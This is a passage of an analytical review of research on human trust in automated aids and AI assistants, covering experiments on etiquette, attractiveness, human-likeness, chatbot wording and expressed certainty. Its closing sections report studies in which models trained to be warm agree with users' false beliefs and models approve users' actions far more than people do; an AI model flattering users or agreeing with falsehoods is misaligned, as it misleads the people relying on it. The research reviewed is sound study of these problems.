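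Users trusted the non-learning robot with a good starting estimate more (0.73) than the adaptive robot that started with none (0.65). Different people took part in the two experiments, so this is a loose comparison, but it suggests designers can gain much of the benefit by finding out what users typically want before releasing a product. These users were all students at one university, and most seem to have cared more about health than time, so a more varied group would give an adaptive robot more to learn.

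Bhat and colleagues also simulated many combinations of human and robot priorities. Misalignment reduced trust mainly when danger was common, and they conclude that alignment matters for trust only in risky tasks. But their simulated people judged each recommendation by whether it gave them a better result than the alternative would have. The model therefore treats misaligned advice as poor performance and cannot represent someone who distrusts a robot's goals despite good results so far. The experiment with real people does not test the conclusion about low risk, because 23 of the 40 sites had gunmen.

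In one simulated pairing, trust was low even though the robot and the person both cared far more about health than time. If gunmen are hiding at 30% of sites, a very cautious robot may recommend protection everywhere, which wastes 15 seconds at each of the other 70%. The advice is right for a person with those priorities, but if they judge it by what happened at each site, the robot will seem wrong most of the time.

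An experiment could separate the effect of goals from that of reliability by assigning cautious drivers to planners with a risk weight of 0.5 or 1.5. At each weight, some planners would make no errors and others would err on a fifth of trips. The driving, hostage, dilemma and gunman experiments did not vary goals and reliability in this way, so they can't establish which matters more to trust.

### Competence plus alignment

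Manzini and colleagues argue that trust in an AI assistant is justified only if the user has good reason to believe it is both competent and aligned. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* defines competence trust as trust that an assistant has the skills to do what it is supposed to do. Alignment trust is trust that the assistant or its developers have the right motives and commitments towards the user, so that the technology fits the user's preferences, interests and values.

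The argument starts from a distinction between trusting people and only predicting what they will do. Philosophers often call the latter "reliance", though Lee and See use the word differently. A person can predict that a shopkeeper will open at nine without any view about the shopkeeper's motives. But someone who hands the shopkeeper their savings becomes vulnerable, and needs to believe that the shopkeeper is well-meaning and competent. An AI assistant with access to a bank account puts its user in a similar position. A good record of booking flights correctly gives the user some protection against mistakes, but not against an assistant that favours airlines that pay its maker a commission.

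Manzini and colleagues also apply both conditions to developers, because developers shape the assistant and have their own interests. They want users to have evidence about the assistant's design, the developer's practices, and oversight by third parties. They consider trust justified when it is well founded given the evidence a person has. Someone can therefore be justified in trusting an assistant with a hidden fault, but trusting an assistant because of its voice is unjustified even if the assistant happens to be good.

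Some philosophers object that trusting a machine is a category error, because machines lack the motives and commitments that trust is about. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, call the prevailing talk of trust in such systems "fundamentally misplaced". Manzini and colleagues reply that people can trust a machine indirectly, by trusting those who designed or checked it. They add that people experience these relationships as trust, and that how people deal with AI systems can't be described as mere prediction, because the systems are too unpredictable.

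The reply about designers is the most convincing, and it is close to Lee and See's view of purpose. People's experience shows that they trust machines, but not that they should. Unpredictability alone does not make trust appropriate either, since the weather is unpredictable and nobody needs to trust it. *Caveat usor Trust and Epsitemic Vigilance towards AI* (2023) takes a middle position. It agrees that some forms of trust require motives or feelings that current AI lacks, but argues that trust can also be an unquestioning attitude, in which a person stops asking whether something is performing its function. People can clearly have that attitude towards a route planner, and a driver who does will be slow to notice that the planner weighs risk differently than they do.

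Serving the user's goals may also harm other people. A planner perfectly aligned with a reckless driver would send them past a school at speed. Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, instead require a trustworthy system to be competent, to respond to the morally important facts of the situation, and to provide public evidence of both. Their account allows a prescription checker to refuse a dangerous request, even when this frustrates the user. However, someone must still decide which facts are morally important, and the user may disagree.

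The two-part condition is also too strict if alignment means identical priorities. The driver with a risk weight of 1 can reasonably follow a planner with a weight of 0.5 when choosing between routes A and B, because both would choose A. Users only need the machine's goals to agree with theirs on the choices they hand over to it. This condition is weaker but still hard to check.

### Judging goals that users cannot see

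Users see a route planner's recommendation but not the weights behind it, and they rarely learn how the other route would have gone. Researchers often measure beliefs about a system's goals by asking people to rate statements. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), for example, uses a questionnaire that includes "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind". People can answer this sincerely after a few minutes with an assistant, but their answers reflect impressions formed from whatever cues were available.

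The maker's own statements are one such cue. A slogan such as "we put you first" is only a surface feature, but a more specific statement is easier to check. If a route planner claims to avoid toll roads, users may notice when it leads them to a toll booth. Declaring conflicts of interest, as an objection considered in *AI loyalty* proposes, does not always let users take them into account. For example, a visitor who knows that restaurants pay to appear in Tseng and Fogg's kiosk still can't tell which good restaurants are missing.

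Reputation and regulation can help where statements do not. Manzini and colleagues describe how patients can have confidence in a hospital without knowing any doctor's motives, because professional rules and laws govern how doctors behave. Such confidence in a product is justified only if someone enforces similar rules for it. A reputation can also outlast the business model that earned it, for instance if a firm that once sold its navigation aid starts giving it away and charging shops to appear on the map. Liao and Sundar favour cues that are expensive to produce. By that standard, refusing such payments is better evidence of loyalty than a promise, because it costs the firm money.

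Other cues that affect trust have nothing to do with goals. Verberne and colleagues had people play a game with a virtual agent. For each of ten routes, participants could plan the route themselves, which was the safe option, or take a risk and let the agent plan it. For some participants, the agent copied their own head movements a few seconds later, and for others it repeated those of the previous participant. Participants let the agent plan more routes when it copied them, although the copying had no bearing on its planning ability or its goals.

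Such effects may persist after people have some experience with the automation. In *Trusting a virtual driver that looks, acts, and thinks like you* (2015), 111 people in a driving simulator met a virtual driver either similar or dissimilar to them. They trusted the similar one more both before and after the drive. As the title indicates, the similarity covered appearance and behaviour as well as thinking, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shared goals. A manufacturer could try to gain the extra trust by making the virtual driver look like the user, without changing the car's driving priorities to match the user's.

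Testing a machine's choices is a better way to find out its goals. An auditor could offer the planner pairs of routes in which the faster one always saves 6 minutes but carries 3, 8 or 15 extra units of risk. A planner with a weight of 0.5 would take the faster route in the first two pairs and the slower one in the third, so the auditor could infer that its weight is between 0.4 and 0.75. If the auditor enters the risk figures directly, a faulty map can't distort the result. The method works because this planner balances only two things. An assistant that handles someone's travel, money and messages would need far more tests.

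## Experiments that vary appearance and reliability together

Several research teams have given people automated aids that differ both in how they look or behave and in how often they are right. An experiment that varied a route planner's goals and reliability separately would closely resemble these studies.

The simplest experiment of this kind is two-by-two. Suppose researchers build four versions of a prescription checker, combining a plain or polished interface with 60% or 80% accuracy. A different group of pharmacists uses each version, and each pharmacist rates their trust in it from 1 to 7. The averages below are invented.

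| | Right 60% of the time | Right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 5 |
| Polished | 5 | 6 |

A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes across the levels of the other. Greater reliability adds 2 points to trust in the plain checker and 1 point to trust in the polished one, so its main effect is 1.5 points. Polish has the same main effect. The two factors also interact, which means that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Polish increases trust in the less reliable checker more than in the more reliable one, and it halves the effect of reliability.

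Researchers often measure the size of an effect with partial eta squared. This is the share of the variation in people's scores that a factor accounts for, after setting aside the variation due to the other factors. For a factor with two levels,

partial eta squared = *F* / (*F* + *df*)

Here *F* is a test statistic that compares the variation due to the factor with the leftover variation, and *df* is the leftover variation's degrees of freedom, which increase with the number of participants.

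### Good and bad manners in the cockpit

Parasuraman and Miller (2004) used this design in a flight simulator to study etiquette. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while an automated aid monitored the engines. When the aid detected a possible fault, it advised them which engine readings to check. Its advice was correct for either six or eight malfunctions out of ten.

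The polite version gave a five-second warning before offering advice, and stayed silent if the user was already making the right check. It also waited for the user to finish one check before suggesting the next. The rude version interrupted without warning, told people to do what they were already doing and hurried them on to the next check.

Guyton (2021) reports in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust* that people diagnosed more faults correctly when the automated aid was more reliable, and also when it was more polite. People using a polite aid that was right 60% of the time did nearly as well as those using a rude aid that was right 80% of the time. Trust ratings also rose with reliability and politeness.

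Etiquette in this experiment involved more than appearance. An aid can stay silent at the right moment only if it can detect what the user is doing. An interruption can also make users lose their place halfway through a check and misdiagnose the fault, however much they trust the aid.

Parasuraman and Miller tested whether interruption alone explained the result. They gave four more people general reminders, such as not to forget the engines, and timed them either considerately or intrusively. The timing made no significant difference to diagnosis or trust, so they attributed the result to the nagging content of the rude messages. But four people are too few to rule out an effect of interruption, and people can ignore a general reminder more easily than a specific instruction.

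### When rude feedback improves performance

Guyton's own experiment kept the two levels of reliability but placed the rudeness after each answer instead of in the middle of the work. The analysis covered 204 students at Clemson University, who took part on their own computers. Half played a taxi dispatcher and had ten seconds to find the taxi and customer closest to each other on a map. The others did the same task as a military commander matching friendly and enemy units, which Guyton expected to feel more serious.

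Each student completed four blocks of 50 trials, with aids that were right 60% or 80% of the time. One kind of aid listed all the possible pairs and their distances in random order, while the other ranked the pairs from best to worst. The polite system praised correct answers and followed mistakes with an apology and encouragement. The rude system showed only "correct answer" when the student was right, and red messages such as "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare" after mistakes.

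In the taxi task, students with the rude system got 68.9% of answers right, compared with 64.3% for those with the polite one. Manner made no difference to accuracy in the military task. It also had almost no effect on total trust, the sum of four ratings with a maximum of 400, which was between 222 and 225 whatever the system's manner. Trust averaged 232 for the more reliable aids and 214 for the less reliable ones. Ranking the options made a larger difference, with averages of 238 for the ranked list and 209 for the unsorted one.

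Two of the four ratings suggest how rudeness could have helped. Students with the rude system were less confident they could manage without the aid (62.8 out of 100, compared with 66.7). When they had the ranked list, they also reported relying on the aid more (59.8 compared with 53). Guyton counts the confidence rating as trust in the automation, but self-confidence competes with trust, as it did in the pasteurisation plant, so a total that combines them can hide opposite changes.

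The 2024 article *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* describes an experiment with the same design. It reports that rude automation increased reliance, which improved performance when the aid ranked the options and was right 80% of the time. The rudeness also increased workload and lowered people's self-confidence.

Relying more on the aid helps only if the aid is more accurate than the student. Suppose a student would get 60% of answers right alone and copies the aid's first choice on half the trials. If the aid is right 80% of the time, the student gets 70% right, and copying it on 60% of trials would raise this to 72%. If the aid is right 60% of the time, copying it more often gains nothing. If the aid were less accurate than the student, rudeness that undermined the student's self-confidence would do harm by leading the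 student to copy it more often.

Self-doubt may not be the whole explanation, since the rude messages were also shorter, and the red ones may have caught people's attention. Guyton suggests that students may have felt more pressure or wanted to beat the rude system. Those with the rude system rated the task's consequences and importance more highly, which supports the pressure explanation.

The published tests comparing polite and rude systems have about 820 degrees of freedom for 204 students, which implies that they count each student's four blocks as if four different people had completed them. This makes small differences between groups look more certain than they are.

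### Attractive agents with poor advice

An on-screen agent's attractiveness has less to do with the task than an interruption does. In *Brains or Beauty*, Yuksel, Collisson and Czerwinski (2017) tested whether it could affect trust as much as the quality of the agent's advice. They drew on research finding that people credit attractive people with other good qualities. Mock juries, for example, find attractive defendants guilty less often.

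Nineteen people answered four sets of 15 general-knowledge questions. They had 40 seconds for each question and could use a search engine on another screen. An agent offered suggestions on six questions in each set. Reliable agents were right on five of the six, and unreliable agents on three. Participants learned whether they were right immediately after each answer.

Each agent had either an attractive face and voice or more neutral ones. The researchers gave the faces the same hair, because hairstyles had affected ratings in a pilot study. Participants rated the attractive faces 4.8 out of 7 on average and the neutral ones 3.9. The voices differed less, at 4.3 and 3.9.

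The table gives the partial eta squared that Yuksel and colleagues published for each factor.

| Measure | Attractiveness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust | .389 | .030 |
| Perceived accuracy | .510 | .079 |
| Correct suggestions accepted | .178 | .585 |
| Incorrect suggestions accepted | .002 | .785 |
| Time spent on questions with suggestions | .260 | .420 |

Attractiveness had a significant effect on reported trust (*F* = 9.642, *p* = .006), while reliability did not (*F* = 0.548, *p* = .469). An *F* of 9.642 with 18 degrees of freedom should give a partial eta squared of .349, not the reported .389, but either value is much larger than the effect of reliability. Participants also thought the attractive agent with three correct suggestions was more accurate than the neutral one with five.

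Yuksel and colleagues conclude that attractiveness is at least as important as reliability in developing trust, and perhaps more so. Reliability's large effects on the numbers of correct and incorrect suggestions people accepted are weak evidence against this conclusion, because reliable agents offered more correct suggestions and fewer incorrect ones. Someone who trusted every agent equally and accepted two-thirds of each one's suggestions would accept, on average, 3.3 correct and 0.7 incorrect suggestions from a reliable agent, and two of each from an unreliable agent.

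The researchers also found that people did not accept significantly more correct suggestions from the reliable neutral agent than from the unreliable agents, although it made more of them. They take this as a sign of distrust. But with only 19 participants, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the numbers were equal.

Time is a more useful measure here. People spent less time on questions when the agent was attractive, which suggests they checked its suggestions less. This is some evidence that attractiveness affected behaviour as well as ratings.

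Part of that effect could have come from human likeness. The attractive voices varied in pitch and rhythm, while the neutral ones had an even tone, and listeners in a preliminary study rated the attractive voices as more human-like. Yuksel and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced participants. They later tested the voices without faces on four people and found no significant differences, but a test with so few people could easily miss one.

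Participants also had little opportunity to learn how reliable each agent was. Suppose they had known that an agent must be right either five-sixths of the time or half the time. Five correct suggestions out of six would favour the higher figure by

[(5/6)⁵ × (1/6)] / (1/2)⁶ ≈ 4.3

to 1. Someone who began with no preference between the two possibilities would still have about a 19% chance of being wrong if they chose the higher one. In practice, participants did not know the two possible values, so the evidence was harder to use. In the Beta model of the two prescription checkers, where a user's first impression counts as much as ten trials, six suggestions would leave the estimates for the reliable and unreliable agents only 12.5 percentage points apart. Their true success rates differed by 33 points.

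The design made reliability harder to learn in another way. Each participant saw only two faces, one attractive and one neutral, and each face appeared once with reliable suggestions and once with unreliable ones. The researchers told participants to treat the agent in each set as independent of earlier ones, but anyone who remembered how a face had performed before would have found it harder to tell the reliable and unreliable versions apart. The difference in attractiveness, by contrast, was visible from the start and never changed.

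The results are reasonable evidence that attractiveness can raise reported trust in an agent people have just met, but they do not establish that it matters more than reliability once people have had time to learn how reliable the agent is. Yuksel and colleagues recommend using attractiveness to get people to engage with reliable agents they might otherwise ignore. But it would also raise trust in unreliable agents, as it did for the one that was right only half the time.

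### Human-like advisers

In Kulms and Kopp's *More human-likeness, more trust* (2019), participants worked towards a shared goal with an adviser that was a computer, a virtual character or a human. They reported more trust in the more human-like advisers, but only the quality of the advice affected whether they followed it.

People can adopt good advice without trusting its source. A chess player who sees that a suggested move wins the opponent's queen will play it, whoever suggested it. If Kulms and Kopp's participants could judge the advice for themselves, they had little reason to consider who gave it. The adviser's appearance might matter more in a task where people cannot recognise good advice.

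Human-like features might also affect how people respond when a machine's performance declines. In *Almost human*, De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) report three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a human gave advice that gradually became less reliable. Trust was more resistant to the decline when the agent was more human-like, a pattern the researchers call trust resilience. The effect was larger when uncertainty was greater. Differences between the agents largely disappeared when the researchers added human-like behaviour intended to repair trust.

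Resilient trust is useful if the problem is temporary, because a person who keeps using the machine will benefit when it works properly again. If the decline is permanent, the same resilience becomes overtrust. A pharmacist who keeps relying on a friendly program as its errors increase is worse off than one who stops using it.

The effect may also be hard to reproduce. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) ran a replication using a vocabulary-learning task. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words, then saw a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer and made a final choice. The agents' reliability fell from 100% to 67.5%, then to 50% and 0%. Trust declined differently for different agents, but the researchers found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. If the words were divided evenly, each person saw only six for each combination of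 agent and reliability, so small differences in resilience would have been hard to detect.

### A warm AI and a plain one

Bailey (2025), in *Human or machine*, reports an experiment that gave people more evidence about reliability. Forty-four participants, 11 in each of four groups, tried to identify 30 places from Google Earth images. A human teammate and an AI suggested answers that Bailey had prepared in advance. The human was right 30% of the time, and the AI either 60% or 90%. Participants saw the correct answer after each image.

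One version of the AI gave only its answer, in a technical style. The other introduced itself as Pixie, expressed enthusiasm about joining the team and wrote warmly, much like the human teammate.

When Bailey asked people at the end how much they trusted the AI, reliability had a significant effect (*p* = .001), while the effect of manner was less clear (*p* = .078). The published *F* values correspond to partial eta squared of about .23 for reliability and .08 for manner. Yuksel and colleagues found the opposite order for attractive agents.

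During the task, participants also marked which teammate influenced each decision, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). Bailey treats this as an indirect measure of trust, although it is still self-reported.

| AI's manner | Right 60% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61.5 | 76.8 |
| Pixie | 65.2 | 68.8 |

Reliability raised the plain AI's influence by about 15 points but Pixie's by only about 4, and this interaction was statistically significant. Bailey reports no main effect of reliability on influence, but the 3.56-point difference Bailey gives for it is for Pixie alone. The average difference across both versions is more than 9 points.

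Bailey interprets the results as showing that people trusted the human-like AI more when reliability was low, but the difference (65.2 versus 61.5) was not significant. The results better support the conclusion that Pixie's influence depended less on how good its answers were. This matters for calibration even if warmth has no effect on average trust, because people then distinguish less sharply between good and poor machines.

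Bailey wrote Pixie's messages to be warmer than the plain AI's, but also drew on the kinds of clue people use to identify places, such as architecture, languages and road signs. The plain AI went straight to the answer. Such clues can help people judge whether an answer fits the picture, so part of Pixie's effect may have come from the information about the place.

This could explain an odd result in the scores. With the less reliable AI, people who had Pixie identified 54% of the places correctly, compared with 46% for those who had the plain version. With the more reliable AI, people who had Pixie scored lower, at 69% compared with 73%. Every group scored lower than the AI itself, although the 90-second limit per image may have kept some people from answering in time.

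In a second experiment, with about 40 people, Bailey varied the use of emojis instead of Pixie's manner. The AI was again right 60% or 90% of the time. Each participant saw ten images with face emojis in the AI's messages, ten with icons such as flags, and ten with neither. Neither emojis nor reliability significantly affected trust, and average ratings ranged only from 63.4 to 66.0 across the conditions.

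People identified more places correctly with the more reliable AI, but they did not rate its performance significantly higher, even though they saw the correct answers. One likely reason is that each person worked with an AI at only one level of reliability. The only other teammate was right 30% of the time, so even the less reliable AI looked good in comparison. By contrast, participants could directly compare messages with and without emojis, and the emojis slightly raised their ratings of the AI's performance.

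### Why the ranking depends on the design

*Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a thesis that used video-based studies, concludes that human-like features may influence trust less than performance does. Yuksel and colleagues suggest that an attractive appearance may matter more than performance. Both rankings depend on how much the researchers varied each factor.

Suppose that trust on a seven-point scale rises by half a point for every 10 percentage points of reliability, while an attractive face adds 1 point. Suppose also that ratings among people with the same version of the machine have a standard deviation of 1.5. With equal groups and no interaction, partial eta squared in a large experiment is approximately

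(*d*/2)² / [(*d*/2)² + 1.5²]

where *d* is the difference that a factor makes to average trust.

| Reliability levels compared | Effect on trust | Partial eta squared for reliability | Partial eta squared for the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 80% | 0.25 points | .007 | .10 |
| 60% and 80% | 1 point | .10 | .10 |
| 50% and 100% | 2.5 points | .41 | .10 |

The face ranks first in the top row, ties in the middle row and ranks second in the bottom row. Its rank changes only because the researchers chose different levels of reliability, since the people are the same in all three rows.

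Researchers must also choose how much to vary appearance, which has no natural scale. Yuksel and colleagues used attractive and neutral faces that differed by 0.9 points on a seven-point attractiveness scale. They left out unattractive faces because designers would be unlikely to create them on purpose, but including them might have produced a larger effect. People may not notice a small change at all, as seems to have happened with the human features of Cockram and colleagues' reactor aid. There is no obvious way to decide whether 0.9 points of attractiveness is a larger change than 33 percentage points of reliability.

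Partial eta squared also depends on whether each person uses every version or only one. If everyone uses every version, the analysis can remove stable differences in how highly people tend to rate, so the same change in trust accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation. Yuksel and colleagues used this design, whereas Bailey's experiment with Pixie compared different people. Their values of partial eta squared are therefore shares of different totals, even where the labels match.

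A designer might learn more by asking how much extra reliability would have the same effect as a given change in appearance. In the invented example, the attractive face has the same effect as 20 extra percentage points of reliability in every row of the table. In Parasuraman and Miller's experiment, polite timing nearly made up for a 20-point difference in reliability when people diagnosed faults. That figure applies only to the polite and impolite versions they compared. If the impolite one had been less irritating, polite timing would have helped less.

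Pixie had slightly more influence than the plain AI when both were right 60% of the time, but less when both were right 90% of the time. Because the effect of Pixie's manner changed direction, it can't be equated with a single amount of reliability.

### When ratings and behaviour disagree

Reported trust and behaviour can respond to different factors because they involve different judgements. People usually rate their trust in the adviser as a whole, so a pleasant manner may raise the rating even if they doubt some of the answers. When they decide whether to follow a particular piece of advice, they may also have other evidence about it or something to lose if they get it wrong.

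Yuksel and colleagues cite a study by Lee (2008) in which flattery from a computer improved people's impressions of it but made them more suspicious of its feedback and less willing to accept its suggestions. One proposed explanation is that the flattery made people examine the available information more carefully.

The following table sets out which factors affected ratings and which affected behaviour or performance in the experiments.

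| Study | What moved reported trust | What moved behaviour or performance |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and Miller | Etiquette and reliability | Etiquette and reliability affected correct diagnoses |
| Guyton | Reliability slightly, but not manner | Reliability and, in the taxi task, rudeness raised accuracy |
| Yuksel and colleagues | Attractiveness, but not reliability | Reliability affected suggestions accepted; both affected time spent |
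| Kulms and Kopp | Human likeness | Only advice quality affected whether people adopted advice |
| De Visser and colleagues | Declining reliability, with less effect for human-like agents | The same pattern appeared in whether people followed advice |
| Hapsari and colleagues | Trust declined differently across agents | Little evidence of resilience in either judgements or choices |
| Bailey, Pixie experiment | Reliability, with no clear effect of manner | Reliability raised accuracy, especially with the plain AI |
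| Bailey, emoji experiment | Neither emojis nor reliability | Reliability raised accuracy |

Several results in the last column concern accuracy, which can rise without any change in reliance. Suppose a person gets 50% of answers right alone and follows an aid on 60% of trials, regardless of how accurate the aid is. They will get 56% right with an aid that is right 60% of the time, and 74% right with one that is right 90% of the time.

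Researchers can avoid this problem by counting how much of the aid's correct advice people accept and, separately, how much of its incorrect advice.

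## Chatbots, whose wording is both interface and output

A chatbot's language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more, generates the content of a reply and its tone together. If a chatbot replies "Great question! Yes, you can take those two tablets together", the compliment and the medical advice come from the same process. Engineers therefore cannot redesign the tone separately, the way they can redesign a control room's display without changing the controller behind it.

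A chatbot's name and the colour of its window are still surface features, because they would stay the same if engineers made the model worse. Its wording is harder to classify, because a different model also writes differently. Like a confidence score, wording is informative only if it differs between right and wrong answers. The phrase "I'm not sure" helps users spot mistakes if it appears mostly beside them, but not if it appears just as often beside correct answers. Users cannot tell which is the case from the phrase alone.

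### Why users often cannot check the answer

People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they have little to compare its reply with. Clumsy writing used to be a clue that a reply might be wrong, but current language models usually write smoothly whether or not they are right. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users reacted strongly to awkward machine translations but much less to fluent ones that lost some of the meaning.

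Mao and colleagues tested whether people notice meaning lost in translation when they can see the original. They had 306 people rate translations shown beside the source text. A language model had written some versions to be easy to read, and the researchers had revised others to keep more of the source. People rated the more faithful versions higher for simple stories, but there was no reliable difference for difficult literary and philosophical prose. Trust in the system followed a similar pattern. Participants gave one overall rating for quality, so some may have noticed the missing content and decided that readability made up for it. Still, showing people the source did not ensure that their ratings reflected how much of it the translation kept.

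Users can also check a chatbot's answer against other sources, but many don't. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which animal has killed the most people. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was wrong half the time. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing views, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some people checked regardless of the question, while others trusted the chatbot by default. Those who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. Participants chose their own sources, so this does not show that AI is the better way to check.

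Accuracy has also risen quickly. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* noted in September 2026 that general-purpose AI systems outperform people on some established benchmarks. Higher accuracy helps users overall, but it makes the remaining errors harder to notice. Someone who checks 20 answers from a chatbot that is right 98% of the time has a 67% chance of finding no mistakes.

High accuracy also makes a user's doubts less useful. Suppose a user doubts 60% of a chatbot's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. If the chatbot is right 70% of the time, 56% of the doubted answers are wrong, but if it is right 98% of the time, fewer than 6% are. The user's judgement is equally sharp in both cases, but nearly every doubt about the better chatbot is a false alarm. A sensible person may stop acting on these doubts and so miss the few real errors.

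### Length and expressed certainty

When people can't check the facts, they judge an answer partly by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that answers from a language model (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini) were right. Each person saw 40 questions, chosen so that the models were confident about some and unsure about others. Participants read the model's explanation but did not see its internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

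For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only about 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. The internal confidence therefore contained information about the models' reliability that their wording did not convey.

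In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the model's stated certainty ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") and whether it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were more confident in answers that sounded more certain and in answers with longer explanations. But the extra length did not help them separate right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference too small to count as a real decline.

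A long explanation might still help an expert who can find the faulty step in it, but most of these participants lacked the knowledge to do so. When they rejected the model's answer to a multiple-choice question and picked another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

Expressed certainty can be useful if it follows the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings from cases where the certainty of the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers did not improve, because they knew which replies to doubt but had no better answers to replace them with.

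A chatbot's answer can also make people more confident in their own. In an experiment with 1,364 participants, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that people reported more confidence in their answers after seeing a language model's, especially when they also saw how confident the model was. Retrieved text can create misplaced confidence too. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with some form of help were too confident when they were wrong, and retrieved passages made them more confident than a model's explanations did.

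### Eight financial advisers and a Reddit assistant

Human-like writing affects how people perceive a chatbot, but its effect on trust is less clear. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. They randomly assigned each person to one of eight designs, which combined a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, the name David or a code number, and a friendly style with small talk or a distant, procedural one.

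On a seven-point scale, human-like communication raised perceived human likeness by 0.29 points. The photograph added 0.20, a borderline result, and the name added less than 0.01. The human-like communication also included cues such as dots that appeared while the adviser was "thinking", so the wording may not explain the whole increase. None of the three features had a significant effect on trust.

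Yet people who thought the adviser more human also reported more trust in it, with correlations of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for emotional trust. Reani and colleagues conclude that perceived human likeness increases trust, and that the added trust in the adviser's competence makes its advice seem less risky. The correlations cannot establish this, because participants rated everything after the same conversation. Someone who enjoyed the conversation, or who already liked chatbots, might give high ratings for both human likeness and trust.

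The randomised comparison does not refute the conclusion either, because the designs changed perceived human likeness too little. In the researchers' model, each extra point of perceived human likeness goes with 0.40 points of emotional trust. If that link were entirely causal, the friendly style's 0.29-point increase in perceived human likeness would raise emotional trust by only about 0.12 points (0.29 × 0.40). An experiment with 1,256 people would fail to detect an effect that small about half the time.

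*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* reports a similar gap between randomised effects and correlations. Its 270 participants, all Reddit users, saw an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. Some saw only a summary, while others also saw topic tags and a fact-check. In half of the cases, a panel explained why the assistant had produced its output. The researchers had prepared the text in advance with Claude 4.8, so everyone in the same group read the same words.

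People who saw three functions rated the assistant as more multifunctional. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, neither the extra functions nor the rationale had a reliable effect on perceived intelligence, human likeness or any of three kinds of trust. A quarter of the people who saw the rationale later said there had been none, which may have weakened its effect.

The ratings were nonetheless closely related. People who thought the assistant had more functions tended to think it more intelligent, and those who thought it more intelligent tended to trust its ability. The randomised comparison offers little support for adding functions to gain trust, although a designer who saw only these correlations might do so. Participants encountered the assistant only once and did not rely on it for anything, so the functions might matter more to people who use them every day.

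### Training a model to be warm

Developers can change a chatbot's manner by training the model further on examples of the style they want. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) examined how this affects its answers. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o.

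The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four sets of questions.

| Type of question | Extra wrong answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.43 points, but it was 11.9 when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user writes that they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

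Extra training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. The changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warmth therefore probably caused most of the damage, although the two styles may have differed in other ways. When the researchers instructed models to be warm instead of training them to be, accuracy fell by a smaller amount and less consistently.

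One possible explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns warmth from their text also learns to avoid contradiction. The warm models generally did as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and math, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

Changing a chatbot's manner can therefore change its reliability, so after an update to its personality, its earlier record may no longer describe it. A prescription checker that keeps its display and its rules in separate programs doesn't have this problem, because a friendlier greeting leaves the rules unchanged. The models in this experiment were older than the best ones of late 2026, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated training might avoid some of the loss of reliability.

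Warmth can also make people more likely to accept a chatbot's errors. Yazan and colleagues compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one that gave the same right and wrong answers. When the answer was wrong, people agreed with the warm chatbot more often.

### Why agreement looks like loyalty

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it tends to agree with users, flatter them or approve of what they have done, even when criticism would be more useful. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families. On average, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In a set of posts where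 the forum had decided the writer was wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

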